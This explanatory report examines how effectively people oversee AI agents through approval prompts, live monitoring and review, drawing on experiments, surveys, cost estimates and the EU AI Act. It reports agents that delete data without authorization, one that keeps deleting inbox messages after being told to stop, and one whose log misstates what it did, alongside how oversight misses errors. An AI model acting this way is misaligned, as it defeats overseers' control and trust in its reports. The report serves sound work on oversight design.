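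### How strong is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favorably.

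Effort matters a lot at an approval prompt, where a reviewer can accept an action with one click but may have to open a log, a database and an email thread to check it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that telling reviewers to be more careful treats attention as a personality trait, and recommends making the evidence easier to check instead.

A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. Among the nine, the evidence for the bias was much weaker in the studies that used experts on realistic tasks.

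Participants in the approval experiments also had nothing to lose, which is a reason for caution about the results. An accountant who has to answer for a payment might catch more than a volunteer. But expertise doesn't always help. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that an attacker had tampered with the agent they were using, and that experts were more easily fooled in some scenarios.

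### Watching a running agent

A person who supervises a running system doesn't have to approve each step, but has to notice a problem before it causes harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues' study of 695 incidents describes failures that people can see but have no real opportunity to stop. PocketOS is an example. Its founder noticed the deletion almost at once, but it had taken only nine seconds.

Supervisors also need a stop command that works. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. A stop mechanism outside the agent, such as one that revokes its access, doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

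In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a web-browsing agent. Twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. They could watch the browser, read a log of the agent's steps, edit its plan and take over.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
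| Collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. In the one failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two. So even a person with a live view may rely on the agent's own report.

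The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, the interface helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. In the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. With only 12 people in each study, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

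### Can companies trace and stop their agents?

Few companies seem to have the tools for this kind of supervision. In October 2026, Salt Labs, part of the security vendor Salt Security, published a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, only 12.5% said they could consistently trace what all their agents did, from the first instruction through every tool to the outcome. More than 60% would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before.

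Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly in production. Most of the others could stop one by hand or by taking the whole application offline. Either method may be too slow to prevent a fast action, and taking the application offline may also disrupt everyone else who uses it.

About half of the respondents (49.8%) had confirmed or suspected an unintended, unexpected or unauthorized action by an agent in the past year. More than 40% of this group reported that an agent had changed or deleted data. The figures combine suspected and confirmed cases, and Salt Security has a commercial interest in making the gap look large.

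Another survey produced more favorable results. For *Agents in Production* (2026), Monte Carlo, which also sells monitoring software, questioned 260 people who build or manage agents at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. It reports that 47% called their systems easily traceable from end to end. The two surveys used different questions, and a team can find its own system easy to trace even if the company can't trace every agent it runs. People who build agents may also rate them more generously than security staff do.

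Monte Carlo's results suggest that authority to intervene isn't enough. Among senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority, but half had already discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about.

### Checking finished work

Reviewers of finished work have more time and can compare the result with the original request. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in programming. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them despite a hidden defect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

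Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

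A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds for longer jobs, people reviewing an agent that is nearly always right will have little reason to stay alert.

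Results also improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Practice may explain some of this, but showing reviewers the errors they missed is easy enough for a company to try.

Even experts with plenty of time miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes experiments on peer review of scientific papers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. Short training sessions helped only modestly.

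Software can help a reviewer search a long record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave some reviewers an audit agent, which answers questions about a research agent's work and can rerun its analyses. These reviewers' findings matched planted errors nine times as often as the findings of people who had only the paper and the code. The researchers were testing their own tool. The audit agent could also search logs that the other group didn't have, so some of the improvement may come from better records.

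### Which errors does a sample find?

Random sampling works well for finding errors that an agent repeats. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 invoices a day and misapplies a discount in 50 of them. If an employee checks 20 invoices a day at random, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After three days it is 95%. If the employee recognizes only 70% of the wrong invoices, the chance of finding the problem within three days is still about 88%, whereas in the earlier example the same error ran for 60 days.

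The calculation assumes that the employee could recognize each wrong invoice. If she doesn't know about the discount either, a larger sample won't help.

Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions offers almost no protection against a single disastrous one. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a day and one of them deletes a database, a random sample of 20 has a 1% chance of including the deletion, and the reviewer would see it only after the database was gone.

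### Four people to approve 2,000 requests

Suppose a company's agents send 2,000 approval requests a day and employees spend one minute on each. Reviewing them takes about 33 hours a day, or roughly four people working full time. If ten of those requests are wrong and the reviewers catch 70% of them, three wrong actions still go through every day.

The 70% figure is an assumption and may be too high. In the experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, people who saw only a short description refused 45% of the unsafe requests. At that rate, five or six of the ten would get through. With the full log, they refused 67.5%, close to the assumed figure.

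But half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, while only one in 200 would be wrong here. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In one of the studies in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling images missed more than half of the target items when those made up 10% of the set, which is 20 times the share that wrong requests would make up here.

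Now suppose the company sends reviewers only the day's 100 irreversible actions, which include two of the ten wrong ones, and they spend five minutes on each action.

| Per day | People review everything | People review irreversible actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 2,000 | 100 |
| Staff time | 33 hours | 8 hours |
| Wrong irreversible actions that get through, at a 70% catch rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
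| The same, if longer review raises the rate to 90% | – | 0.2 |
| Wrong reversible actions that get through | 2.4 | 8 |

The company saves 25 hours a day but lets through 5.6 more reversible errors. If finding and repairing each one takes less than about four and a half hours of staff time, the company still saves time overall, even if the extra minutes don't improve the catch rate, which Yan's results suggest is possible.

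Finding the errors is the hard part. The company could spend some of the 25 hours checking random samples, which would help more than a one-minute glance at every request.

The choice of agent also affects supervisors' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 2,000 cases a day, the first would need 192 more reviews daily. A company that compared only the systems' accuracy would miss this difference.

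### What do official texts require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the article, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they should stay aware of the danger of automation bias. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each action.

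High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the article is more likely to cover an agent that rejects loan applications than one that issues refunds to shoppers. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 gave companies more time to prepare by moving the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

Singapore has a framework for agentic AI, and NIST, the US standards agency, is working on standards for agents. Neither has the legal force of the EU act.

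Anthropic, whose products would have to comply, opposes rules that require people to approve every action an agent takes. Resilient Cyber quotes its argument that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." Anthropic would prefer rules based on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The experiments support its doubts about approval, but participants also missed many errors when they monitored agents or reviewed their work. A regulator could test approval, monitoring or review by asking companies to plant known errors and report how many their supervisors catch.

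### Should people still approve actions?

The main argument against having humans approve each action is scale. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one supervisor can't review every decision made by a fleet of agents that runs continuously, so the supervisor's task becomes choosing which agents need attention. Resilient Cyber concludes that human approval isn't reliable as the main safeguard and that companies should build firm limits into their systems.

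In destinationCRM's *The New AI Risk for Marketers*, Stu Sjouwerman, who runs an AI company, claims an "emerging consensus" among senior cybersecurity executives that having a human in the loop isn't viable, and that supervision on the loop is replacing it. He names none of these executives and cites no survey. In a survey reported by PPC Land, only 4% of teams had given up approval altogether.

Those who defend human approval mostly want it only for serious actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) would let agents browse with only a log and a later check, but would generally require a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions by rule, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Anthropic similarly advises people to personally review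 high-stakes production changes.

The two sides therefore agree more than their slogans suggest. Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every file search, and even Sjouwerman recommends approval thresholds. They differ more on which actions count as serious. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that steps that change something may need confirmation, while steps that only read may not. If one action in ten changes something, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would need up to 200 confirmations. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, requiring approval only for those would reduce the daily number to 16.

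Even 16 approvals a day, at five minutes each, take about 333 hours over 250 working days, which costs roughly $13,300 at $40 an hour. The company in the earlier example had a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million deletion, or an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Its reviewers would have to catch about two thirds of such deletions for the approvals to pay for themselves. A company that couldn't survive the loss might accept a lower catch rate. One with a tested, separate backup would have much less to lose, and could use the hours to check records instead.
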